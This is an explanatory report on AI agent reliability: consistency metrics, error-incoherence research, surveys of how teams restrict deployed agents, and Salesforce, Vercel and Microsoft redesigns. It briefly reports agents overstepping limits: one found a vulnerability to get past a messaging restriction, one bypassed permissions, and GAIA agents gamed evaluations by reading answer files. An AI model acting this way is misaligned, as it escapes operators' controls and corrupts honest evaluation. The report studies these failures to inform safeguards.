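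The researchers therefore also measured how often an agent gave higher confidence to a task it got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would give 0.5. This score has generally improved on τ-bench, including from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, but it has not noticeably improved on GAIA, and some of the newest models scored worse there. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the simulated customer's replies in τ-bench give the agent a hint about whether it has succeeded, while an agent researching a GAIA question on the web gets no such hint.

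Newer models also broke fewer rules. On the dashboard's leaderboard, the least accurate agent broke a rule in about a third of tasks, and the best agents did so in 1% to 2%. Most violations were mild, and the most common kind on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than other models, but their lead in reliability was smaller than their lead in accuracy, and they were not more consistent on τ-bench.

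Nearly every model coped well with failing tools and altered formats, but the failure test may have been too easy. In the published pseudocode, the software that simulates a failure also retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. The agent would see a failure only if all three retries failed, or in about 2% of calls instead of 20%. Rewording the request was a harder test for some models, especially on GAIA, where an agent that misreads a research question can run an entirely different search. An agent that misreads an airline request still makes one of a few possible tool calls.

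### Why weaker models can look more consistent

Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they can solve a problem in more ways.

An agent can also score high on consistency by failing consistently. The four most accurate agents on the leaderboard, which succeed on 75% to 80% of tasks, have the highest outcome consistency, from 0.81 to 0.87. The least accurate agent, which succeeds on only 16.7%, is next at 0.80. The ten agents in between score from 0.55 to 0.73. So agents are most consistent when they nearly always succeed or nearly always fail, and a weak model that improves may become less consistent before it becomes more consistent.

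According to Princeton's *Methodology*, the team compares only successful runs when measuring how consistently an agent orders its actions, so failure can't explain those results. Two agents with accuracies of 27.6% and 44.2% scored 0.75 and 0.76 for repeating the same order, while the two most accurate agents scored 0.63 and 0.68. This fits the idea that stronger models have more ways to complete a task. But weaker agents presumably succeed mostly on easier tasks, which need fewer steps and leave less room for variation.

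All the agents repeated the same kinds of action more reliably than they repeated the order of those actions. Suppose the refund agent looks up the purchase, searches the policy, tracks the parcel and pays the refund. On the next run, it tracks the parcel before it searches the policy. It used each tool once in both runs, so it gets the maximum score of 1 for the kinds of action. To score the order, the researchers count the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, divide by the length of the longer sequence, and subtract the result from 1. This example needs two changes in a sequence of four steps, so the score is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5.

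Rabanser and colleagues take this gap as a sign that agents plan inconsistently. Some of it comes from the measures, since using a different tool usually lowers both scores while changing the order lowers only one. The order score also doesn't distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones. Tracking the parcel before reading the policy is harmless, but if an agent pays before reading the policy, the shop loses control of the payment, even though the agent used the same four tools. An auditor would have to read the traces to know which kind of variation an agent shows.

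The researchers note that an agent that tries different routes may get past an obstacle that would stop one that always takes the same route. They advise teams that value this flexibility to leave the order score out.

### Whether longer reasoning makes errors more random

An agent that makes the same mistake every time is easier to debug than one that makes a different mistake on each run. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested which kind of mistake becomes more common as models reason for longer and as they get larger. Most of them worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. They borrowed a standard formula from statistics:

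error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error that remains after averaging a model's answers over many attempts, and variance is how much individual answers differ from that average. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its average answer is right but individual answers vary.

Error-incoherence is easiest to follow for the study's coding tasks, where software tests check the model's work. If a model passes a given test with probability p, its error is 1 − p, its bias² is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which equals p. So a model that passes a test on 90% of attempts has an error-incoherence of 0.9 on that test, because a retry after a failure will usually pass.

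Error-incoherence can rise while outcome consistency also rises, because Princeton's score describes all the runs and error-incoherence describes only the failures. When p goes from 0.5 to 0.9, Princeton's score rises from 0 to 0.64 and error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.9. A model can therefore become more "incoherent" in this sense by failing occasionally instead of constantly, which most users would welcome.

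Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 attempts per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open-weight Qwen3 models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, 500 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, and questions about attitudes relevant to AI safety, such as whether the model would accept being switched off. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions on all of these tasks.

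Models take longer on difficult questions, so this might only mean that their answers vary more on those questions. To check, the researchers split the attempts at each question into those shorter and those longer than the median. The longer attempts had about the same accuracy but much higher error-incoherence. This doesn't prove that length causes the incoherence, since an attempt that goes wrong early may run long and end in an unpredictable answer.

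By contrast, giving models a larger reasoning budget raised accuracy, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. A developer who raises the reasoning setting should therefore not expect more random errors. An unusually long run on a familiar task might still be worth flagging for review.

The results for model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, were less incoherent than small ones on easy questions but more incoherent on the hardest ones. The researchers call the trend on the hardest questions noisy, and the Llama 3 models did not show it on the general-knowledge test. The larger models made fewer errors overall, but on hard questions their bias shrank faster than their variance.

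The team found a similar pattern in a toy experiment. They trained small models (47,000 to 5 million parameters) to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, so the models learned where to go sooner than they learned to stay on course over many steps.

Hägele and colleagues infer that failures of advanced AI will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their experiments support this only weakly. Nearly all the tasks had a known right answer, and the researchers believe that training had not rewarded the wrong thing on them. Where training does reward the wrong thing, they expect bias to dominate as models improve. They also don't explain why errors vary more in longer runs.

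When the researchers asked Sonnet 4 a safety question about being disconnected, it switched between two opposite answers on almost every attempt. They picked this example because its answers varied unusually much, but it shows that a single answer to such a question can give testers almost no evidence.

Averaging several answers reduces variance. With o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, up to 32, while bias stayed the same. Hägele and colleagues consider this impractical for agents acting in the world, because an agent usually can't undo its actions. A company that uses a model to approve refunds could still ask it several times before issuing each one, but would have to pay for every answer.

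### Whether a more elaborate agent is more reliable

Developers can also try to make an agent more reliable by having it review its own work. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) compared two agent designs. The simpler one, ReAct, uses nearly the same loop as the refund agent. Reflexion adds a step in which the model reflects on its failures and revises its approach.

Gupta used 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, and ran each one twice per condition. Code checked the final database state, so no model judged the outcome. On the original requests, agents using Gemini 2.0 Flash passed 97.5% of runs with ReAct and 96.3% with Reflexion. When Gupta reworded the requests and added irrelevant details and corrections, the rates fell to 90.0% and 86.3%. ReAct agents recovered from 38 of 47 tool failures, compared with 35 of 52 for Reflexion agents.

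Gupta concludes that simpler designs hold up better under stress, but the evidence is limited. Each of those pass rates comes from 80 runs, so the designs differ by one run on the original requests and three on the reworded ones. The difference in recovery is larger but could still be chance. Both models in the study, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are old. There is no sign that the extra reflection helped, though there are too few runs to conclude that it hurt. The results are consistent with the evidence in *The Horizon Gap* that self-review alone is unreliable.

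The more expensive model brought no clear benefit either. GPT-4o cost 82 times as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash and was 0.6 percentage points less reliable overall. Rewording made a bigger difference than the model or the design.

### Would enough capability make reliability a non-issue?

An agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, so better models might become more consistent without any special effort. The mathematics partly supports this. If an agent's average accuracy is a, its outcome consistency is at least (2a − 1)², which is 0.36 at 80% accuracy, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. The leaderboard also supports it, since the four most accurate agents are the most consistent.

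Rabanser and colleagues reply that the argument holds only when accuracy is nearly perfect, and that current models are far from that on realistic tasks. For example, an agent would need an accuracy of about 97.4% to guarantee an outcome consistency of 0.9. They also expect researchers to keep writing harder tests as models improve. Companies may likewise give agents harder work, moving from simple refunds to disputed ones as soon as the simple ones go well. An agent's accuracy on its actual work could then stay well below 97% for years, even though it would be nearly perfect on the tasks it started with.

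Below that level, two agents with the same accuracy can need very different safeguards, as with the two 60% agents above. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the required reliability should depend on how much the agent does alone. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant to a programmer who reads every suggestion, but a poor choice for an unsupervised refund desk. They also accept that some work needs less consistency, such as brainstorming, where a tool that produced the same ideas every time would be useless.

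The objection is strongest for the kinds of reliability that have improved along with accuracy, such as calibration and rule-following, and weaker for consistency on open-ended tasks, which has changed little despite two years of better models. The researchers suspect that developers have deliberately trained models for calibration and safety but not yet for consistency, though they can't confirm this because the companies keep their training methods secret. If the researchers are right, consistency could improve quickly once developers train for it.

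The study's small size limits the conclusions it can support. With 26 airline tasks, outcome consistency falls by 0.038 if one task goes from always succeeding to succeeding half the time, which is more than the difference between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. The broad pattern across 15 models is more reliable than any comparison between two of them, but it still rests on one customer-service test and one set of research questions.

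The team also used only one harness for each test, and the harness can matter as much as the model. On a separate leaderboard for scientific programming, Princeton reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did much better in Anthropic's Claude Code than in the team's own harness. It scored 77.8% in Claude Code, and 95.5% after the team corrected grading errors by hand. Nobody knows how much a better harness would change the consistency scores. The team plans to test Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex next.

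The Princeton team's GAIA harness had faults that could have distorted the results. In earlier runs, a missing software component made agents fail every task that involved an Excel file, and failing every time would count as perfect consistency. Agents could also open a file containing the right answers, and many went to websites that host copies of the answers. The team fixed these problems for the final version.

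It also corrected the formula for outcome consistency. The old formula gave zero to any task on which the five runs disagreed, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five scored no better than one that succeeded at random. The new formula gives the four-out-of-five agent 0.36. AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, in which members of the team announced the first draft, described only modest gains in reliability across 14 models. The team reached the same conclusion after making the corrections and adding newer models.

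## How teams with deployed agents limited them in 2025

An agent that fails unpredictably can still be useful if it does little on its own, and most teams with deployed agents in 2025 seem to have relied on this. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 such teams and surveyed the developers of 86 systems for *Measuring Agents in Production*. They found that teams mostly coped with unreliable agents by restricting what the agents could do and having people check the results, and that few teams retrained the models.

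### Who took part

The researchers, led from UC Berkeley, gathered their data between April and November 2025. For the interviews, they started with teams they knew at large technology companies, then looked for teams in other industries, company sizes and countries. Of the 20 systems covered in the interviews, 14 were in full production and six were in late pilots. The researchers advertised the survey at a Berkeley summit on agents, in a Berkeley online course, at a meetup and on social media. Of the 306 people who responded, 86 had a system in production or a pilot, and the main results cover only those 86.

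Pan and colleagues did not sample teams at random. Some companies don't let their engineers give interviews, the survey probably reached mostly people in the researchers' own circles, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. The researchers therefore present their figures as evidence of how practitioners work, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The study also leaves out agents that never reached users, so it can't show whether the restrictions helped teams deploy their agents.

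Respondents could skip any question, so some of the best-known figures come from far fewer than 86 people.

| Practice | Result | Base |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs at most ten steps before a user must step in | 68% | 60 survey responses |
| Agent runs at most four steps | 47% | the same 60 |
| People check the agent's output | 74% | 31 survey responses |
| Another model judges the output | 52% | the same 31 |
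| Agent follows a predefined workflow | 16 of 20 | case studies |
| Team has no benchmark set | 15 of 20 | case studies |

Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points for the 68% figure and about 15 for the 74% figure.

### What the step counts mean

The survey asked how many steps or cycles an agent could run "until user input is required". The answers may not reflect limits that somebody set. The refund agent from the kettle example might count as a four-step agent because its job is short. A follow-up question offered three explanations for the number of steps: the complexity of the problem, the unpredictability of the agent's planning, and preset limits. Only the last is a deliberate cap, so the share of teams that imposed one may be well below 68%.

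The interviews are better evidence that teams chose short runs on purpose. Several teams said agents made more mistakes as tasks became more complex, and that they had people check the work. Some also capped the number of steps or model calls to keep response times down, usually setting the cap by rule of thumb. Compounding errors are another reason to keep runs short.

Longer runs were more common when Pan and colleagues included prototypes and research systems. They infer that teams experiment with autonomy and then limit it before deployment. But they didn't follow any system from prototype to product, so it may instead be that the more autonomous prototypes never get deployed.

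A step limit alone also does little to reduce harm, because an agent can make a bad payment on its first step as easily as on its fortieth. The interviewed teams mostly dealt with this by controlling what the agent could access.

### How teams restricted their agents

One team built an agent that helps clinicians prepare requests for insurance approval. It always looks up the patient's coverage, then assesses whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The agent decides how to do each part but can't change the order, much like the step-by-step agents in Schabert and Peters's experiment. A second model scores its confidence in each answer. Experts check the low-scoring answers and a random sample of the high-scoring ones.

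The team has good reason to keep people involved. It may learn of a mistake only when somebody loses money or a patient's approval is delayed, and it spent months collecting and labelling data because no public data existed. Teams without a benchmark set (tasks with known answers) relied on user feedback and A/B tests, which compare two versions of a system on real users. These methods can show that an agent has got worse, but teams relying on them can't easily confirm that a fix works before customers encounter it.

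Another team's agent investigates failures in live online services. It has read-only access, so it can examine the service but not change it. The agent writes a bug report and proposes a plan, and an engineer decides whether to carry it out. Six of the 20 teams used read-only agents. Read-only access prevents the agent from damaging the service directly, though an engineer in a hurry could still follow a bad plan. It also doesn't keep data private, and 69% of the survey respondents who answered a question about data said their agents retrieved confidential information.

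The same team put wrappers between the agent and its production tools. A wrapper is a small piece of software that allows only a few operations. For example, it might let an agent request the last hour of errors from one service without giving it a command line on the server. A different company gave its agent the same permissions as the employee using it, but found that the agent could bypass those permissions when a tool's permissions conflicted with a document's.

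Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore without constraints. The agent moves code to newer versions of Spark, a system for processing large amounts of data. It can write and run any code in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the real environment, and its changes reach the real code only after automated checks pass. This arrangement suits code because a compiler and tests can reject many bad changes within minutes, and nothing in the sandbox affects a customer, whereas the insurance team has no comparable test for whether a treatment was necessary.

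Waiting for a person also caused few problems for most of these teams. Of 53 survey respondents, 66% could tolerate response times of minutes or longer, and 15 of the 20 interviewed teams had agents that could work in the background. Interviewees said an agent that took five minutes was still more than ten times faster than assigning the task to a colleague. The main exceptions were voice agents, which have to keep up with a conversation.

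Pan and colleagues conclude that reliability was the main challenge in development. Their survey supports this less clearly than their interviews do. Eleven of 29 survey respondents ranked "core technical performance" first, but that category also included speed, scalability and computing resources.

### Why teams kept old models running

A team that builds software-development agents kept older models in service alongside newer ones because upgrades broke its agents. Developers write prompts, tools and tests around the behavior of a particular model. Suppose an old model tends to approve doubtful refunds, so developers tell it in capital letters to escalate anything unusual. A newer model that follows instructions more closely might then escalate half the cases, which would make it worse at this job even though it may be better in general. Concern about upgrades also discouraged teams from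 fine-tuning, or training a model further on their own data, since they would have to repeat the work for each new model. Fourteen of the 20 teams used models without fine-tuning them.

The problem persisted in 2026. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build software-engineering agents and surveyed 80 more for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* They describe a "change nothing, change everything" effect, in which a provider updates a model and an agent starts planning or using its tools differently, even though its developers haven't changed their code. One interviewee got different scores from two runs of the same model and harness, and so couldn't tell whether a failure came from chance or a design flaw. "The regression test itself is broken," the interviewee said. Keeping the old model at least removes one possible cause of changed behavior, until the provider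 retires it.

Usage data also show that teams adopt new models quickly but keep using old ones. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, which draws on more than a thousand customers of its monitoring software, found that 22% of organisations still used GPT-4o in March 2026, nearly two years after its release. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 17% in its first month. These data don't show whether teams keep an old model because they fear an upgrade or because they haven't got round to it.

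### A lasting preference or a response to weak models?

Pan and colleagues think human oversight could last as a deliberate design principle. In *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) at Surge AI read the same ten-step figure as a sign that the models weren't good enough. They tested models on 150 customer-support tasks at a simulated computer-parts shop. In December 2025, even the best model, GPT-5.2, failed about 40% of the tasks.

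That failure rate is a good reason to have people check an agent's work, but a weaker reason to limit its steps. Many of the failures they describe happened within a few steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, searched for graphics cards by "Vortex Labs", although the brand was one word in the database. It found nothing and told the customer that the shop didn't carry them. A ten-step limit would not have caught this mistake. The models are also a year old now, so if Ritchie and colleagues are right, teams should already be loosening their limits.

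Some limits will probably disappear as models improve. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees said that fallbacks built for a weaker model "turned into shackles" on a stronger one. Limits meant to contain harm may become more necessary as agents become more capable. In one case from the interviews, an agent in a production system spent nearly an hour writing scripts until it found a vulnerability and got past a restriction on broadcasting messages, where a weaker agent might have given up. Of the builders surveyed, 80.8% considered it effective to enforce high-risk limits outside the prompt, through measures such as sandboxes, minimal permissions and human authorisation.

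*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that people cannot approve every action as agents' tasks get longer. It recommends that people step in at defined points, depending on how risky and reversible an action is, and that developers relax approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable.

### What had changed by late 2026

No later survey seems to have repeated the question about steps, so it isn't clear whether most deployed agents still stop within ten steps. The evidence on permissions is better. *The 2026 AI Engineering Report* (2026), an annual survey by the investment firm Amplify Partners, found that 89% of teams using agents let them write data, up from 52% in 2025.

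Most teams that gave agents write access still required human approval. *The 2026 State of AI Engineering* (Yaron, 2026) reported that 61% of the 1,048 respondents gave agents write access with human approval, 24% gave it without approval, and 9% gave read-only access. Notion (2026), which helped run the survey, reported that 25% of agent users gave write access without approval. A year earlier, Amplify Partners (2025) found that 13% of respondents with agents in production let them act completely independently.

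So independent action may have roughly doubled, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Different people answered each year, and about 68% of the 2026 respondents worked at organisations with fewer than 100 people. The 2026 answer options also referred to agents that teams use internally, which would include coding assistants. The wording of the options matters a great deal. In a survey by the software company Nylas, reported in PPC Land's *Agentic AI is already in production*, 4% let agents act without any approval, but 52.6% chose a middle option that required approval for only some actions.

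Testing seems to have changed less than permissions. In Yaron's figures, 61% of respondents reviewed outputs by hand and 27% had a test set with known answers. Pan and colleagues' interviews found a similar share with such a test set, five of 20 teams. In LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, a late-2025 survey by a company that sells tools for building agents, 52.4% of respondents ran offline evaluations, though that term may include much looser testing than checking against known answers.

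Human approval may also be a weaker safeguard than these figures suggest. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 users of coding agents between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Like the teams of 2025, they favored read-only access (98.1% were more willing to grant it) and isolated environments (82.2%). But only 47.7% believed they read permission requests carefully, 20.6% approved them by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". The paper also cites an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Participants had explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped the agent's task.

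Two field reports from November 2026 suggest that how teams limit agents increasingly depends on the type of work. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026) describes an agent that assisted with every incident at an online data-reporting service for eight weeks. The eight on-call engineers still made the decisions, as people did on the incident team that Pan and colleagues interviewed a year earlier.

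By contrast, the agent in *MLE Agents* (2026) designs and tests machine-learning models for a recommendation system, and it runs continuously without waiting for anyone. Engineers steer it by editing files that it reads before its next experiment. When an earlier version failed eight times in a row at tuning one part of the training process, they told it to work on the models' architecture instead. As with the Spark agent, software can score its work automatically, but the score was misleading because it rewarded models for predicting trivially easy clicks. The engineers had to change the agent's objective while it kept running.

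## Why Salesforce added fixed logic and Vercel removed it

Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed kept their agents inside a predefined workflow. In late 2025 Salesforce, which sells customer relations software, moved its agent product toward the same approach. That December Vercel, which sells tools for building and hosting websites, reported that one of its own agents had improved after engineers removed most of its specialised tools. Both companies said their earlier design had been unreliable. Nearly everything known about these changes comes from the two companies, and each sells products that suit the design it recommends.

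### Why Salesforce changed Agentforce

Companies use Salesforce's Agentforce to build agents for work such as customer service and sales. In the original design, a language model matched each message to a topic, picked an action and wrote the reply, so even a simple exchange took at least three model calls. Developers steered the agent with written instructions. According to Salesforce's guide to the redesign, the old system did not record which steps a customer had completed and could not enforce the order of steps. An agent might send a customer back to a finished step, and a workflow that passed its tests could take a different route in production.

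In *Agentforce's Agent Graph*, an October 2025 interview, Phil Mui, who leads Agentforce's software engineering, described agents that lost track of their goal. One agent helped people fill in a home builder's inquiry form, but if someone asked about the weather in Austin, it could fail to return to the form. Mui's *Building Enterprise AI Agents That Are Both Autonomous and Reliable* (2026) describes an engineer's test of an early refund agent. The engineer typed "my very valid and very verified email", and the agent accepted this as proof of identity and prepared to pay.

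Longport, relaying a report by the news site The Information, described failures at a customer too: Vivint, a home-security company that uses Agentforce to support 2.5 million customers. Vivint told its agent to send a satisfaction survey after every conversation, but sometimes the agent didn't, and no one could identify why. Vivint and Salesforce then set up a trigger in code to send the survey. Muralidhar Krishnaprasad, Agentforce's chief technology officer, said in the same report that models begin to omit instructions when given more than eight.

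If each of Vivint's customers contacted the agent once and it sent the survey 99% of the time, 25,000 people would not receive one. At 99.9%, 2,500 people would still miss out. A missing survey does little harm, but a company could hardly accept an agent that skipped identity checks before refunds at the same rate.

The Information reported that Salesforce executives had been telling customers that Agentforce sometimes works better when it relies less on language models, and its headline said that their trust in the models had declined. Madhav Thattai, chief operating officer of Salesforce AI, rejected that reading in an interview with Morgan, *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* He said the models remained central but followed complex processes less consistently, and that in finance or healthcare "90% consistency is not okay". The two accounts differ mostly in emphasis. Salesforce's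 *A Practical Guide to Reliable AI Agents That Work* acknowledges that the company's first agents did not always behave as intended, even with detailed prompts.

### What Agent Script fixes and what the model decides

Salesforce's answer was Agent Script, a language in which developers combine fixed logic with instructions for the model in the same file. Salesforce calls this "hybrid reasoning". Agent Script was in pilot when Winkelmeyer (2025) introduced it in October, with a public beta due in November. The redesigned Agentforce became generally available in February 2026.

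For the refund desk, a script might look like this in simplified form, supposing that the customer has signed in and chosen an order:

```
before_reasoning:
    run verify_customer       # sets identity_ok
    run check_refund_rules    # sets refund_ok
reasoning:
    "Explain the policy kindly and answer questions."
    pay_refund  available when identity_ok and refund_ok
after_reasoning:
    if refund_paid: run send_survey
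```

The first and last blocks run as ordinary code, the first before the model receives any input. In the second block, the model talks to the customer and chooses which actions to take. The platform leaves `pay_refund` off the model's list of tools until both checks have passed, so a customer cannot persuade the agent to use it before then.

Salesforce's example is a bank transfer. Code checks that the customer has given both accounts and a valid amount, compares the amount with a limit, and fetches the balance. The transfer tool appears only after these steps. Code then fills in the accounts and the amount from stored values, so the model cannot garble them. If the balance is too low, code calculates the shortfall and the model explains it.

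The model still interprets what the customer wants and usually picks the subagent (the newer name for a topic) to handle it. If it mistakes a refund request for a delivery question, the agent never applies the refund rules. Mui suggests asking how much "subjectiveness" is acceptable at each step. Deciding whether a customer has proved her identity should involve no judgment, but the model can ask for an order number in almost any words.

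The best argument for fixed logic is that only something outside the model can stop it from going ahead without a required step. Better prompt wording just makes the model more likely to perform the step. Fixed logic also helps with diagnosis and audits, because an engineer can read the condition that allowed a payment, and a bank can show that the required check ran.

Fixed logic has its own faults, and the refund script above contains two that Salesforce warns about. First, both conditions remain true after the agent has paid, so the payment tool stays available and the model may pay again. The developer has to add a variable that makes the tool unavailable after the first payment. Second, the survey may be skipped, because the platform skips `after_reasoning` when the model shows the customer an action's result that the developer has marked as displayable. If the payment confirmation is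 displayable, the survey again depends on what the model does.

The first block can also cause errors because it runs again after every tool call and every new message. A developer who put a charge there, expecting it to run once, could bill a customer several times in one exchange. Engineers can find these faults by reading the script and the platform's documentation, which Vivint could not do for its missing surveys. But Salesforce's posts give no failure rates from before and after the change, so the number of failures the scripts prevented or introduced is unknown.

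### How Agentforce changed in 2026

Salesforce's *TDX 2026 Roundup* (2026), published in April, announced that the company had made Agent Script's specification and compiler open source. It also told developers to expect coding agents to write the scripts for them. One language model would then write the rules that restrain another, though a person could still read and test them. Salesforce also introduced a beta service for exporting complete session traces and a pilot of A/B testing, both of which address the difficulty of diagnosing a live agent.

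Later releases gave agents more freedom in some kinds of work. In August, Salesforce (2026) announced Claudeforce, a partnership with Anthropic that lets Claude use Salesforce's data and workflows under Salesforce's rules, starting with 37 prebuilt sales skills. *Salesforce agents gain a runtime that pursues goals over weeks, not chats* (Rijo, 2026) describes seven ready-made agents that the company launched in September. Marshall, which handles back-office processes, follows fixed logic and records every action. Hunter finds and contacts potential buyers, and can work towards a goal for weeks, adjusting its plan as circumstances change. Hunter was still in pilot, with general release planned for November. Rijo points out that the announcement did not explain how companies decide when Hunter must ask a seller for approval.

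Salesforce now sells both loosely and tightly controlled agents, so it has not rejected autonomy entirely. Two of its product managers, Kharrat and van Leuken, describe six levels of control, from agents that choose actions freely to agents governed by Agent Script.

### How Vercel replaced 17 tools with two

In Slack, Vercel's agent, d0, answers employees' questions about company data. It turns each question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases, and runs the query. Vercel's *We removed 80% of our agent's tools* shows the code of the old version, which had 17 tools, including ones for searching the data catalogue, working out how to join tables, writing a plan, checking syntax and explaining results. Engineers had also selected in advance what information the model would see, because they expected the model to get lost in the database's structure or invent table names.

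The engineers spent more time maintaining all this than improving the agent. They had to add another patch for each unusual question and readjust the restrictions for each new model. They then gave the agent a general tool for running shell commands in a sandbox and kept its existing tool for running SQL. (The post refers to "a single tool", but its code lists both.) The sandbox holds files that define the company's business terms and describe how its tables connect. If someone asks how many customers renewed last quarter, the agent can search those files for "renewal", read the definition and write the query.

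Vercel compared the two versions on five queries:

| | 17 tools | Two tools |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Average time | 274.8 seconds | 77.4 seconds |
| Average tokens | about 102,000 | about 61,000 |
| Average steps | about 12 | about 7 |

The rise from 80% to 100% therefore comes from a single query. An agent whose true success rate was still 80% would get all five right about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). Vercel calls the queries representative but doesn't explain how it chose them.

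The gain in speed is more convincing. The old agent failed one query after 724 seconds and 100 steps, while the new one succeeded on it in 141 seconds and 19 steps. The reported averages imply that the old agent averaged about 163 seconds on the other four queries and the new one about 62, so the improvement doesn't depend on one bad run. The step counts are doubtful, because the old agent's five queries include one of 100 steps and so must average at least 20, not the reported 12. Both versions of the code specify the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, so a model upgrade probably doesn't explain the results.

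A larger test on Vercel's own blog shows that general tools are not always better. In *Testing if "bash is all you need"*, Goyal had agents answer questions about GitHub issues and proposed code changes. Goyal works at Braintrust, which sells software for testing AI systems. At first, an agent that queried a database with SQL answered every question correctly, while one that used shell commands on the same data stored as files got 52.7% right, used about seven times as many tokens and took nine times as long.

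Faults in the shell tool and wrong answers in the test itself caused some of that gap, which narrowed considerably once the engineers corrected them. The most reliable agent had both SQL and a shell. It ran a query and then searched the files to check the result, which used about twice as many tokens as SQL alone. The new d0 also has both, so Goyal's results fit Vercel's and suggest that d0 benefits from its remaining specialised tool as well as from losing the others.

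Vercel also warns that the redesign worked only because its files were consistently named and clearly documented, and many companies' databases are not. Microsoft (2026) tested systems that turn questions into SQL on databases with obscure column names and badly organised data, and reached about 75% accuracy after various experiments.

### How Microsoft simplified its Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft's Azure SRE (site reliability engineering) Agent investigates and repairs failures in online services. In *Context Engineering Lessons from Building Azure SRE Agent*, team member sanchitmehta (2025) describes a start much like Vercel's. The engineers didn't trust the model in production, so they built a separate tool with its own restrictions for each action. Within two weeks the agent had more than 100 tools and a prompt that resembled a policy manual. The agent handled the situations they had planned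 for but did badly in others.

They replaced many of the tools with `az` and `kubectl`, command-line programs for managing Azure services and Kubernetes clusters that models had already learned to use in training. But they also divided the work among specialised agents that handed cases to one another, and this stopped working well as the number of agents passed 50. The agents almost always failed to solve problems that needed more than four handoffs. Some passed a case back and forth without making progress. Others kept searching within their own specialty when the cause was elsewhere, because a Kubernetes agent, for example, had no knowledge of networks. The team ended up with five core tools and a few generalist agents.

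In one case, a deployment of the team's own infrastructure failed, and the new agent checked the logs, found a quota error, looked up the subscription's limits and filed a request to raise the quota. The old version would have missed this because it had neither an agent for that service nor a tool for filing support requests.

*The Agent that investigates itself* (sanchitmehta, March 2026) describes a team that put source code, operating instructions and notes from earlier cases into files that its agent could search with ordinary commands. On kinds of incident that the engineers hadn't prepared for, the share of investigations that addressed the real cause, as judged by the on-call engineer, rose from 45% to 75%. The post doesn't give the number of incidents or separate the effect of more freedom from that of better information, and it stresses how much the agent gained from reading the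 source code.

The same post contains evidence for the older approach. Before the change, the agent's best results came from incidents for which engineers had prepared plans, queries and specialised agents. This worked only for incidents that somebody had foreseen, and the team couldn't keep up with the rest. Engineers reviewed 50 investigations a week while the agent carried out 10,000.

Microsoft still saw a use for fixed procedures. The first post describes plans to let the model write a short script for the platform to run when steps must happen in a particular order. The team also had the model look for anomalies by writing code to analyse measurements, instead of reading long lists of them. That task had been the largest source of tool failures, and after the change there were none.

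### Do constraints become obsolete?

Vercel argues that restrictions can stop being useful as models improve. Engineers add a restriction to compensate for something a model does badly, but it also hides information, needs maintenance and may conflict with other restrictions. These drawbacks remain when a better model no longer needs the restriction. Vercel writes that its restrictions "became a liability" with Opus 4.5, and it advises developers to build for the model they will have in six months.

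Amazon's experiment gives this some support, since releasing a procedure one step at a time helped the weakest model and lowered the scores of the strongest. The redesigns are weaker evidence. Vercel's test can't rule out that 17 tools were always too many. To show that a better model had made the old tools obsolete, Vercel would also have to run both versions of d0 with an older model and find that the old tools had once helped. Microsoft's team credits its gains to general capabilities and careful management of what the agent reads, and treats better models as a basic requirement.

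The argument also applies to some restrictions better than others. A skilled model may not need a tool that finds the right way to join two tables, but no model can verify a customer's identity from the conversation alone. A more capable model might skip the identity check less often, but customers can still lie, and auditors will still want proof. Enforcing the check does little harm if the model would have run it anyway. The harmful restrictions are those that encode a wrong assumption, such as counting the kettle's refund window from the day of dispatch.

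### Whether the cases conflict

Vercel and Microsoft mostly removed restrictions on how their agents look for information, while Salesforce mostly added restrictions on what an agent may do before certain checks have passed. In a recorded talk about d0, Vercel says the agent queries the company's data warehouse through a read-only schema, so Vercel still kept a firm limit on the agent's actions.

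The tasks also differ. A developer can list the required steps of a bank transfer in advance, but a question about company data may need any combination of tables. Salesforce's own guide recommends leaving more decisions to the model for open-ended support and low-stakes inquiries.

An error by d0 usually does less harm than one by a refund agent, partly because an employee reads the answer before acting on it. If d0 invents a column name, the database returns an error and the agent can try again. But a query that joins the wrong tables may return a believable number, and the employee may not notice the mistake because she didn't already know the answer. This problem is worse with payments, since a customer who receives a refund she wasn't owed has little reason to report it.

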